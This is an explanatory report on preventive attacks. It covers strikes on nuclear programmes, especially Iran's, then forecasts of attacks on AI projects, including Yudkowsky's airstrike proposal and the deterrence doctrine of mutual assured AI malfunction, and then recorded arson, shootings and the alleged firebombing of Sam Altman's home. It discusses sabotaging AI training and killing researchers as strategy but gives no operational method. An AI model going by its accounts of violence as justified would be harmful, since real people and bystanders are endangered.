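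The estimates vary so much largely because of uranium that Iran had already enriched. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, put the stock at about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs, and enrichment to 60 per cent reduces that to fewer than one. Most of the work of enriching the stock to weapons grade is therefore done, and a fairly small number of centrifuges could finish it. The IAEA estimates that each bomb would need about 42 kilograms of this material, so the stock would be enough for about ten.

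The bombing also made the programme harder to monitor. On 12 June Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that morning. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

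### The war that began in February 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, on a much larger scale. They wanted to do more damage to the nuclear programme, and this time they also hoped to bring down the government (O'Hanlon and Talmadge (2026), in *After the strike*). Trump's other aims included destroying Iran's ballistic missiles, Sullivan (2026) reported in *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* in June, when the two sides had a preliminary peace deal.

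The deal did not hold, and American strikes had resumed by July. American intelligence analysts thought the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position and described the two countries as stuck between peace and war (Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026)). In September Trump was threatening to bomb Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026).

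The attackers hit nuclear sites in this war too, but assessments of the result differ. In *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain*, the Israeli commentator Ben-Yishai (2026) put the total delay to the programme at three to five years. In August, Jakes (2026) reported in *Trump Vowed to Thwart Iran’s Nuclear Program. Here’s Where That Stands* that officials and experts thought the war might have slowed the programme but had not stopped it. Ellie Geranmayeh, who monitors the programme for a European research organisation, told Jakes that "the capability is largely still there".

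These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different things. Rebuilding an enrichment industry of the old size would take years, and three to five is a reasonable guess. Making one or two bombs would need far less. If Iran can recover its uranium and has even a small working enrichment plant, it could have the uranium ready for a bomb within weeks, though turning it into a weapon might take months more. If the uranium is buried under rubble and the centrifuges are gone, the delay is much longer. Iran had apparently not decided to build a bomb, so the attacks may have delayed its ability to build one rather than an actual effort to do so.

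The IAEA cannot narrow the range because Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since June 2025. A government that fears more bombing has an obvious reason not to reveal where its uranium is. Iran said in November 2026 that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while it was under threat of attack, but it promised to resume its obligations when conditions allowed (Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026)).

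*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability? (2026)* finds that between 2023 and 2025 Iran became less secure as its nuclear capability grew. Other causes contributed, including the defeat of Iran's allies in Lebanon and Syria. But being close to a bomb did not protect Iran from attack, and its leaders could conclude from this that they should either give up enrichment or finish a weapon.

### Which programmes states attack

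According to Fuhrmann's history, by 2007 states had attacked the nuclear programmes of four countries that lacked nuclear weapons: Germany (through the Norwegian plant at Vemork), Iraq, Iran (at Bushehr) and Syria. They had seriously considered attacking those of at least six more: Israel, Pakistan, India, South Africa, China and North Korea. For instance, Egypt drew up plans against Israel's reactor at Dimona in 1967, and in the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African plant. Scholars list about thirty countries that have ever explored nuclear weapons, so roughly one programme in eight was attacked, and about a third were either attacked or seriously considered for attack. These rates are far higher than those for nuclear power stations or research laboratories.

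Fuhrmann and Kreps used their list of attacks and serious plans to test what makes a programme a target. They found that a history of violent conflict between two countries strongly predicted that one would attack the other's programme or seriously plan to. Algeria, for example, was unfriendly to Israel and may have wanted a bomb, but the two had never fought a major war against each other, and Israel did not attack Algeria's reactors. In 2020 another team reran the original data and code and got the same estimate for the effect of past conflict, nearly three times its margin of statistical error. This confirms the calculation but doesn't show that the pattern would hold in new cases.

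Authoritarian governments were also more likely to be attacked. Every country without nuclear weapons that suffered a strike was undemocratic, even though the democracies Australia, Britain, France and India also considered or built a bomb. The pattern is weaker for planned attacks, since Egypt planned to strike Israel and Pakistan considered striking India, both democracies. Only four programmes were attacked, so the evidence for this pattern is limited.

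Fuhrmann and Kreps found no sign that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers, although leaders do discuss both. India called off its raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant partly because it expected condemnation, and fear of a wider war helped stop the United States from bombing North Korea in 1994. These concerns seem to matter most when a government is not convinced that the other state's nuclear programme poses a severe danger.

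States attacked nuclear facilities 16 times between 1942 and 2007. The peacetime raids caused modest delays, and wartime raids generally achieved less, because bombs missed or the attackers did not know where the important sites were. Horschig counts 70 attacks since 1942 because she also includes assassinations, sabotage and cyberattacks. Assassination was the most common method. Seven of the 70 came in the two years after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, compared with an average of less than one a year before. The increase looks real but may be overstated, because recent covert attacks are easier to find than old ones. The list also includes cyberattacks on American laboratories, which were almost certainly not meant to stop the United States from getting nuclear weapons.

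### Why some programmes recover

The Belfer Center's summary suggests that the effect of a raid depends on how advanced the programme is. A country at the start, such as Syria, may decide that rebuilding would cost too much, or find that no foreign supplier will help it again. A country that has mastered the whole process, such as Iran, can rebuild sooner and has a greater stake in doing so. Iraq's programme in 1981 was closer to Syria's stage than to Iran's, yet Iraq rebuilt it on a far larger scale.

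Iraq differed from Syria mainly in its leader's determination and its supply of engineers. It had lost its reactor but hardly any of its scientists, and it had oil money. It bought centrifuge technology from West Germany and uranium from Brazil, Portugal and Niger. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis how to scatter and disguise their factories, so that no single raid could do as much damage again. Syria had bought its reactor, which it probably could not have built alone, and did not replace it.

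Iran was well placed to recover from attacks on its nuclear programme. It made its own centrifuges, so it could replace those that Stuxnet broke. It had thousands of trained people and several sites, some underground, and its leaders treated enrichment as a matter of national pride. Bombing a building destroys the machines inside it, but the country can make more unless the attacker also finds the workshops. Suppressing such a programme probably requires repeated attacks, as Israel and the United States found when they went back to war eight months after the first campaign.

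### The law on attacking nuclear sites

The United Nations Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Israel claimed self-defence for its 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor. The Security Council rejected the claim and, with American support, condemned the raid. The IAEA cut off technical assistance to Israel. The United States delayed the delivery of a few fighter aircraft, but it also threatened to reconsider its role in the IAEA if the agency suspended Israel, and the attempt to suspend Israel failed.

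A more specific rule dates from 1977, when governments added two protocols to the Geneva Conventions. These forbid attacking a nuclear power station if doing so could release radiation and cause severe civilian losses. Castelli's *How can we protect nuclear facilities?* explains that the protection does not extend to other nuclear sites, such as research reactors, and that a power station can lose it if it directly supports military operations. The protection therefore did not cover Osirak or Natanz. Israel has not signed the protocols, and the United States and Iran have signed but not ratified them.

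Sweden proposed broader protection in the 1980s, but members of the European Community thought it too ambitious, and the effort ended. Some regional agreements are stricter. India and Pakistan have promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and neither is known to have broken that promise. An African treaty contains a similar ban.

Elsewhere, states have often ignored the rules. Since 1980, Iran, Iraq, Israel, the United States and Russia have all attacked nuclear sites. Russia, which did ratify the first protocol, attacked and occupied Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia power station in 2022. Israel called its campaign of June 2025 "preemptive", but Castelli thinks that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's speech suggests it was preventive instead, which is much harder to justify in law.

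A strike on a nuclear programme is most likely to work early, when the target has one reactor and little experience. It is also hardest to justify legally then, because the attacker cannot plausibly claim that a nuclear attack is imminent. By the time the danger is close enough to make a better legal case, the programme has usually spread to several sites.

States that attack nuclear programmes have faced light penalties. Horschig finds that other governments have mostly responded with only verbal condemnation, and that their response depends on whether the target complains. Few leaders criticised Israel in 2007, when Syria could hardly protest the loss of a reactor it denied building. By contrast, the IAEA's governing board condemned Israel within a week of the raid on Osirak in June 1981. In November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany used a meeting of the same board to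 accuse Iran of "stonewalling" over access to the sites that the United States and Israel had bombed (Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

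## Predictions that AI projects would be attacked, 2005–2025

Governments bombed nuclear programmes because they feared what a rival would do with a finished weapon. Years before any serious attack on an AI company, several writers on AI predicted that similar fears would lead people or states to attack AI projects. The attacks they predicted ranged from the murder of executives to missile strikes on data centres.

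### De Garis's war over machines

Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who built artificial brains, made the most extreme prediction. His book *The Artilect War* circulated as a draft in 2001 and was published in 2005. An "artilect", short for "artificial intellect", was a machine with trillions of trillions of times the mental capacity of a human. He expected humanity to split between "Cosmists", who would want to build artilects almost as a religious duty, and "Terrans", who would try to stop the Cosmists because a superior machine might regard people as pests.

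In a 2008 summary of the book, de Garis described how the argument would turn violent. Household robots would become cleverer every year until the public noticed, and political parties would form around the question. As alarm grew into panic, people would assassinate the heads of AI companies and burn robot factories. The Terrans would then have to act quickly, since nobody could defeat an artilect once it existed. They would seize power and kill Cosmists by the million, but the Cosmists would have expected this and armed themselves. De Garis thought the war would kill billions.

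The Terrans' reasoning is the usual case for a preventive strike. It justifies killing millions only if the Terrans can be nearly certain that artilects would destroy humanity and that the killing would prevent it.

De Garis had little evidence for a war on this scale. De Garis estimated billions of deaths by extending the trend in death tolls from the Napoleonic Wars through the two world wars, but no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. Lecture audiences usually split about evenly when de Garis asked whether humanity should build artilects, but these votes do not show that the opponents would kill to prevent it.

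The prediction about executives and factories looks more accurate, given the attacks of 2026. It was also easier to make, because by 2001 Kaczynski had bombed computer scientists and the Earth Liberation Front had burned laboratories.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more concerned about governments. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he argued that a government would probably nationalise any project on its territory that seemed close to producing a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at almost everything. He also argued that a powerful state might try to steal or seize a foreign project, and might destroy it if that failed.

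### Yudkowsky's proposal for air strikes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, believes that AI smarter than humans would probably kill everyone. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to pause their largest training runs, the computations that produce new models, for six months. Yudkowsky replied in TIME that this was far too little and called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Under his proposal, states would shut down the big clusters of AI chips, limit the computing power anyone could use for training, and track every chip sold. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

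Some readers took this as a call for violence, and Yudkowsky added two clarifications within days. In the first, he wrote that all law ultimately rests on force, since the police may shoot someone who resists arrest, but that lawful force differs from unlawful force. For example, he thought local rules against new construction were wrong, but he did not endorse shooting a city councillor who enforced them. In the second, he denied having proposed nuclear strikes. He meant that the allies should bomb the data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He wanted them to announce this in advance because he thought unclear commitments had started both world wars. He did not expect governments to adopt the plan.

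Vice's headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, was blunt but reasonably fair, because Yudkowsky had written that diplomats should treat preventing extinction by AI as more important than preventing a full nuclear exchange.

His claim that the force would be lawful is harder to defend. A commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a repost of the article on a forum for effective altruists, objected that no treaty allows its members to attack a country that never signed it, unless that country attacks first. Yudkowsky had cited Israel's raid on Osirak as a precedent, but the commenter, who approved of the raid, pointed out that it was illegal. The UN Security Council could authorise a strike, but Russia could veto one on a Russian data centre, which was Yudkowsky's own example. The Osirak raid is also a doubtful example of success. Yudkowsky thought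 that without it Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait, but the evidence from Iraqi scientists makes that unlikely.

Critics also worried that some readers would ignore the difference between an air strike by governments and an attack by a private person. Someone who believes that AI will kill everyone unless it is stopped, and who doubts that governments will ever act, may feel entitled to act alone. Yudkowsky rejected private violence, but in making his legal argument against it he conceded that unlawful force is not always wrong, and he mentioned John Brown, the American abolitionist who took up arms against slavery.

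His own plan contains a better argument against private violence. He insisted that the ban cover every country and every army, because a single project anywhere could cause the disaster. Nobody can impose a worldwide ban by attacking one company or one executive. The other companies would carry on, and governments might become less willing to listen to people who want a treaty.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

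*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, argued that states would sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects even without a treaty, and that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. It called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

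According to the argument, a country that alone controlled a superintelligence could invent new weapons much faster than any other country, and might even find a way to disable other countries' nuclear forces. Other governments could not rely on its promises to use this power peacefully, and they would also be in danger if the country lost control of its superintelligence. They would therefore want to stop the project whether or not they expected it to go as planned.

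They would also need a sign that the danger was close. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed watching for the point when AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves, with each generation designing the next. They called this an "intelligence recursion" and thought it could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.

A rival that saw a recursion coming would try to disrupt it. It might first secretly corrupt a training run, then launch open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres or threaten targets unrelated to AI. A government that expected this response would have little reason to attempt a recursion. To make the stand-off safer, the paper recommended that states tell each other how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and open them to inspection.

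MAIM depends on interrupting a project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation after an attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They note that the threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.

Delaney put rough probabilities on the argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, assuming that the United States leads in AI and China is the worried rival. He gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. He thought that if China did expect this, there was a 60 per cent chance that it would attack and delay American AI by at least six months. He then gave a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

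The three probabilities multiply to about 25 per cent, which Delaney presents as the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more. But his second step already includes that delay, so by his numbers its chance is 42 per cent. The 25 per cent is the chance that the delay occurs and the United States also backs down. Neither figure includes the possibility that the threat alone persuades the United States to slow down, which is how deterrence is supposed to work.

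### Would a rival know when to strike?

AI improves gradually, without any event as unmistakable as a missile launch, and foreign spies would have to judge its progress from a distance. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that a country could approach superintelligence in steps so small that none seemed worth a war. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. A model trained to write better software will probably also be better at AI research, and its abilities can keep growing after training ends.

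Governments could easily misjudge a rival's AI progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud service. Officials who count chips could also miss a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a strong model that had needed far less computing infrastructure than its American competitors.

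Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would probably take months or years to produce a superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice. They also argue that deterrence does not need an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has blacked out the American power grid. If two governments misunderstood each other about AI, a minor act of sabotage would show that one of them had gone too far.

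This answers the complaint about vague thresholds well, but it doesn't solve the problem of detection. Everyone would notice if the power grid went down, whereas a recursion could happen inside an ordinary-looking data centre. Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand them. But as MIRI points out, a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

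### Could sabotage stop the work?

Developers save copies of a model during training, so after most cyberattacks they could go back to an earlier copy and lose only some of the work. Physical attacks would have to reach a large share of the computers. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney expect that developers could spread training across several sites or move it underground.

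Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that it would be hard to bury them. The supply of advanced chips is also fragile enough for a powerful state to block it for months or years. A developer could protect itself against all this, but it would lose time to its competitors.

At present, sabotage could probably delay a leading AI project but not stop it. MIRI reports that in war games about superintelligence, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. Iran's nuclear programme similarly continued after Stuxnet damaged its centrifuges.

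A delay may not be enough to deter anyone. Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND argue that a country which halts its own AI project loses roughly as much as it would if a rival wrecked it, so it may as well continue and hope the rival is bluffing. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat could still push a determined country towards less dangerous research methods and force it to spend money on defence. That may be true, but it is a weaker claim than their original one, that no power would dare to try.

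### Would it lead to war?

Mazarr and his colleagues warned that two governments watching each other for signs of a breakthrough could end up in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". If each expected to be attacked as soon as it got close to one, each would have a reason to strike first. Even a cyberattack might be too risky, since a 2018 American policy document left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a very damaging one.

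Hendrycks and Khoja say that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and exist with or without MAIM. A country with weak AI, such as Russia, might start a war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. In their view, agreed warnings and limited sabotage would at least give governments something to try before war. They also suggest that other states could treat a bid for dominance through superintelligence as an act of war. Treating it that way would make sabotage easier to justify but compromise harder.

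The nuclear record suggests that the United States and China would hesitate to bomb each other's data centres. When states bombed nuclear programmes to prevent a weapon, the target countries did not yet have one, and the United States did not attack China's programme even before its first test. Today both countries have nuclear weapons. Covert sabotage is much more likely, since states have often used it without starting a war. Delaney also lists assassinating leading AI researchers among possible Chinese actions, and considers it less likely than cyberattacks but more likely than missile strikes. The killing of Iranian scientists shows that some states will do this, though so far against much weaker countries.

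Several critics want to reduce the temptation to attack instead. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each makes its own harder to destroy. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and over many steps, so that no single moment would give either side total power. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, likewise recommends making American AI more resilient, whatever course the technology takes. MIRI would keep the threat of attack but apply it much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which rivals can observe more easily than a model's abilities.

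### Secrecy or openness

Mazarr's plan includes hiding and dispersing AI facilities. AI companies could conceal what their unreleased models can do, where they train them and who does the most important work. But they could never hide completely, because they need customers, investors and large amounts of electricity.

Concealment protects a project from lone actors better than from states, and it may frighten states. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that an opaque, heavily defended race would "invite panic and uncontrolled escalation". Strong defences have a similar drawback. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, a rival could stop one only with missiles.

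*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that MAIM therefore requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep models away from criminals and terrorists, but open enough for rival states to follow their progress and sabotage them. A state with enough access to monitor a project may also be able to steal its model, and others might then steal it from that state.

Openness does not always calm rivals either. If a project really is close to giving one country overwhelming power, an honest report of its progress would give other countries a reason to attack. The country would therefore be most tempted to hide its work when the work was most dangerous. Its rivals would know this, so they might treat silence as a warning, as Flyorov did when American papers on fission stopped appearing. AI Frontiers predicts that governments might also spread false information to make their AI look less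 advanced.

Secrecy also makes it harder to object lawfully, because residents cannot speak at a hearing about a laboratory they have never heard of, and legislators cannot regulate risks they do not know about. Hearings may not prevent violence; protesters destroyed the vines at Colmar despite consultation. But a company that hides a danger gives its critics a legitimate grievance and will probably face more anger if the danger becomes public later.

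A company can publish some information and keep the rest secret. Publishing a model's code or weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) helps competitors to catch up. In a 2017 article on openness in AI, Bostrom worried that this would intensify the race and leave the leading developer less time for safety. Publishing test results and safety plans reveals much less, and lets governments and the public judge the risk. Neither kind of publication requires a company to reveal where its engineers live or how it guards its buildings. The best policy is probably to be open about what the models can do and secretive about personal details and physical security. The locations of large data centres are a harder case, because inspectors and attackers both need them.

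### Drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit commercial data centres in the Gulf. Amazon said that drones had "directly struck" two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another drone had damaged a site in Bahrain by landing nearby (Fortune, *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services*, 2026).

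The strikes damaged buildings and cut power. Amazon divides its data centres in the Emirates into three separate groups so that customers can keep working if one fails. Two failed together, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Amazon confirmed to The Record that the attacks had disrupted about 60 of its cloud services (*Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*). *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reported outages in banking and payments. Amazon expected a "prolonged" recovery because of the physical damage, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

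Iran confirmed that it had deliberately targeted Amazon, according to Tom's Hardware. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, the American military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's AI model Claude on Amazon's cloud, but has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its work. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies.

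Wildeford and Delaney wrote that people regarded missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. A year later, Iran struck Amazon's data centres during a war. But there is no sign that Iran was trying to stop anybody from building a more powerful AI, or that the strikes delayed the training of one. Iran was also already under heavy bombardment, so it had less to fear from escalation than China would in peacetime.

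The strikes also exposed a weakness in the advice to build data centres far from cities. Distance would reduce the number of people killed in an attack, but it would not protect bank payments handled in the same buildings. To limit harm to the public, companies would also have to train their most advanced models at different sites from those that run everyday services.

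## Attacks and threats against AI companies and data centres, 2020–2026

Outside wars, small groups and individuals carried out most of the attacks on AI companies and the infrastructure around them. They burned power cables, fired at a councillor's home and, prosecutors allege, tried to kill the head of OpenAI. For many of the attackers, AI was only one of several grievances, and some had no interest in it.

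### Phone masts and Covid-19

In early April 2020, during Britain's first Covid-19 lockdown, people began setting fire to mobile-phone masts. They believed a rumour that 5G, the newest generation of mobile network, caused the disease. In one version its radio waves weakened the immune system, and in another they carried the virus. Radio waves cannot carry a virus, and Covid-19 was spreading fast in countries with hardly any 5G, such as Iran.

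By early May there had been about 77 suspected arson attacks on British masts, and telephone engineers had reported dozens of cases of abuse. Many of the masts carried only older networks. One of the masts attacked served a temporary hospital for Covid patients in Birmingham. Michael Whitty, who burned a mast near Liverpool, went to prison for three years.

Arsonists also burned masts in the Netherlands and Canada. Lubrano cites the attacks on 5G networks as evidence that anti-technology violence has attracted the far right as well as anarchists. Some of the arsonists may have belonged to these groups, but police caught few of the British ones, so their politics are mostly unknown.

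The fires hardly slowed the rollout of 5G. In July 2020 the British government banned mobile companies from buying new 5G equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, and it expected this and earlier restrictions to delay the network by two to three years. Nobody has attributed a delay anywhere near that long to the arson.

Unlike most earlier violence over new science, the mast fires had no militant group behind them, and they began within weeks of the rumour. Fear of a disease that was killing hundreds of people a day in Britain probably drove people to attack, much as militant groups had elsewhere.

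The rumour also made it easy to misread other attacks. On Christmas Day 2020, a man blew up himself and his vehicle outside a telephone company building in Nashville, Tennessee, cutting off phone service over a wide area. Reporters soon suggested that he feared 5G, but the FBI concluded that he had meant to kill himself and found no broader ideological motive.

### A plot against an Amazon data centre

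In April 2021 the FBI arrested Seth Pendley, a Texan who planned to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia. Someone had reported his posts on a militia forum, and an undercover FBI employee had given him dummy explosives. Pendley pleaded guilty and was sentenced to ten years in prison.

He hoped to knock out most of the internet, hurt the FBI and CIA, and provoke the government into a reaction that would turn Americans against it. Even a real bomb would have been very unlikely to knock out most of the internet, because no single building carries that much of it. His reasons had nothing to do with AI, but if he had succeeded, his attack would now appear in any list of attacks on the industry that AI depends on.

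### The Vulkangruppe

In Europe, anarchists did most of the damage, usually by cutting off electricity. Lubrano attributes at least 13 attacks since 2011 to the Vulkangruppe ("volcano group"), the German network that sabotaged Tesla's power supply. Statements claiming responsibility use several versions of the name, so outsiders cannot tell whether the same people carried out all the attacks.

On 5 March 2024, arsonists set fire to an electricity pylon near Tesla's factory at Grünheide. Production stopped for several days, and Tesla put its losses at several hundred million euros. The group accused Tesla of destroying the environment, using up scarce water and exploiting workers. It also objected to surveillance, but AI was at most a small part of its complaint.

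The factory's local opponents were already doing fairly well by lawful means. In a non-binding poll in February, residents of Grünheide had voted against Tesla's plan to expand the site, and in May the council approved a smaller expansion. The sabotage cost Tesla a great deal of money but did not stop the factory from growing, and the residents had probably won the reduction before the fire.

On 3 January 2026, arsonists burned power cables in Berlin, cutting off electricity to 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses in freezing weather. Some had no power for four days. The Vulkangruppe claimed the attack as resistance both to the fossil-fuel industry, the target of an older campaign, and to data centres, whose demand for power is growing with AI.

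The target was poorly suited to the complaint about AI, because large data centres, unlike most flats in Berlin, have their own backup generators. Those who spent days without heating were overwhelmingly residents who had nothing to do with AI, and there is no sign that the power cut delayed any work on AI.

### Meudon and other sabotage in Europe

The European arson most closely connected with AI happened in November 2025 at Meudon, near Paris. An anarchist cell set fire to a construction site belonging to Equinix, an American data-centre company that was building an "Artificial Intelligence Campus" with the power and cooling that AI training requires. The cell accused Equinix of complicity in mass surveillance and genocide, claiming that it worked with firms developing AI for border control and for weapons used in Gaza. The attackers objected to how armies and border police use AI now,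 not to the risk of human extinction. Lubrano reports no estimate of the damage or of any delay to the site.

Similar complaints about technology and state power motivated several attacks on electricity supplies. In 2022 anarchists cut the power around Grenoble, in the French Alps, to disrupt a microelectronics company and a semiconductor company that they blamed for policing and "enslavement". Thousands of people and hundreds of businesses lost electricity along with the two firms. In September 2025 arsonists cut the power to the Adlershof technology park in Berlin. Tens of thousands of households were without power for days, and the damage came to tens of millions of euros.

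On 7 April 2026 attackers used incendiary devices against the building site of a new technology centre at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, a university in Pisa, Italy. The same day, attackers in France used incendiary devices against electrical installations around Bourges that supply arms factories. Anarchist cells claimed both attacks and denounced the links between technology, research and war.

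Some of Lubrano's other cases have a weaker connection with AI. Saboteurs disrupted French high-speed railways at the opening of the Paris Olympics in 2024, affecting about 800,000 passengers, and an email later described the Games as a "testing ground" for mass policing. Lubrano suggests that this concern may have included AI surveillance, which France had authorised for the Games. This inference is plausible, but an email about policing is too little evidence to count the sabotage as an attack on AI.

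Attacks on Tesla dealerships in the spring of 2025 are hard to classify for a different reason. Anarchist websites had published calls to burn Teslas, describing them as symbols of surveillance and of environmental harm passed off as green innovation. Fires followed in cities including Toulouse, Rome, Berlin and Dresden. But peaceful crowds were also protesting outside Tesla's showrooms at the time because its chief executive, Elon Musk, was working for the US government. Either grievance could have motivated an arson that no one claimed. Musk also owned an AI company, xAI, but neither campaign was mainly about it.

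Italian police arrested a 26-year-old in Rome on 3 April 2026, before any attack, and accuse him of preparing terrorism inspired by Kaczynski. He ran an Instagram account with more than 200,000 followers and allegedly used it to spread instructions for making weapons. He wanted to bring down technological society as a whole, so AI would have been only part of what he opposed.

Lubrano describes all this as an escalation. The run of incidents in early 2026 supports that, but the broader European figures Lubrano cites do not show a steady rise. Left-wing and anarchist attacks made up 46 per cent of terrorist attacks in Europe in 2023, 26 per cent in 2024 and 36 per cent in 2025, according to Europol, the European Union's police agency. These shares depend on how many attacks jihadists and others carried out, and they include many attacks unrelated to technology.

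### The threat to OpenAI's offices

On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco offices to stay inside after police received a call about a man who had allegedly threatened to hurt people there. The company told its staff that the man had been associated with Stop AI, a group that wants to ban the development of advanced AI and whose members had blocked the entrances to OpenAI's offices.

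Stop AI said one of its members had assaulted another in a dispute over money and had renounced nonviolence. The group feared he might get a weapon and use it against OpenAI's employees, so it warned the police and the company. Nobody attacked OpenAI's offices, and no criminal charge over the threat is publicly known. It is unclear whether he had planned an attack or had only said alarming things to people who knew him.

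Even so, the threat briefly disrupted OpenAI's work. It was also the first widely reported case in which someone from a group worried about extinction by AI appeared ready to attack an AI company. Earlier threats against the data-centre industry had come from people, such as Pendley, with other grievances.

### Shots at a councillor's home

In the early hours of 6 April 2026, someone fired shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre. No injuries were reported. A note under his doormat is the main public evidence of a motive, and no court has established who fired the shots.

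If the note is genuine, the attacker targeted someone whose vote could help decide whether a particular building went up. That makes the shooting more like the Luddites' attacks on individual hosiers than like Kaczynski's bombs. Such an attack could in principle stop a project, because a frightened councillor might change his vote, but this one is not known to have done so.

Gliha and Freeman described threats to other officials, but nobody has published a reliable national count of them. Most opponents of data centres use ordinary politics, which has been far more effective than the shooting. According to *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026), this political opposition had put about $130 billion of American investment in AI data centres at risk by mid-August 2026.

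### The firebomb at Sam Altman's home

At 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, a man threw a lit Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate, and ran away. At about 5 a.m., a man began hitting the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair. Security staff said he told them he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama there and found him carrying kerosene and incendiary devices. Nobody was hurt at either place.

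In *Criminal Complaint*, the fullest public account, FBI agent Villalobos (2026) swore that cameras at both sites appeared to show the same man. The complaint was meant only to show sufficient grounds to arrest Moreno-Gama, and it leaves out evidence that did not serve that purpose. No jury has yet weighed the allegations.

Moreno-Gama was 20, came from Spring, a suburb of Houston, and worked part-time in a pizzeria while attending community college. By 10 April he had been in San Francisco for several days. Police records show that he first arrived at a hotel there on 6 April, the day of the shooting in Indianapolis. He had probably left Texas before he could have heard about Gibson, so the shooting probably did not prompt his attack.

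### What he allegedly wrote

Police found Moreno-Gama carrying a three-part document. He had apparently emailed a version of it to people at his former college on the day of the attack.

In the first part, "Your Last Warning", he wrote that he had "killed /attempted to kill" Altman. The wording suggests he wrote it before he knew how the attack would end. This part also contained the list of AI executives, board members and investors, and in it he called for crimes against them. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026) adds that he asked others to join his movement.

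The second part was headed "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction" and discussed the danger AI poses to humanity. Investigators also found that he had warned online that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction. The third part was a letter telling Altman, if he survived, to take it as a sign from God to redeem himself.

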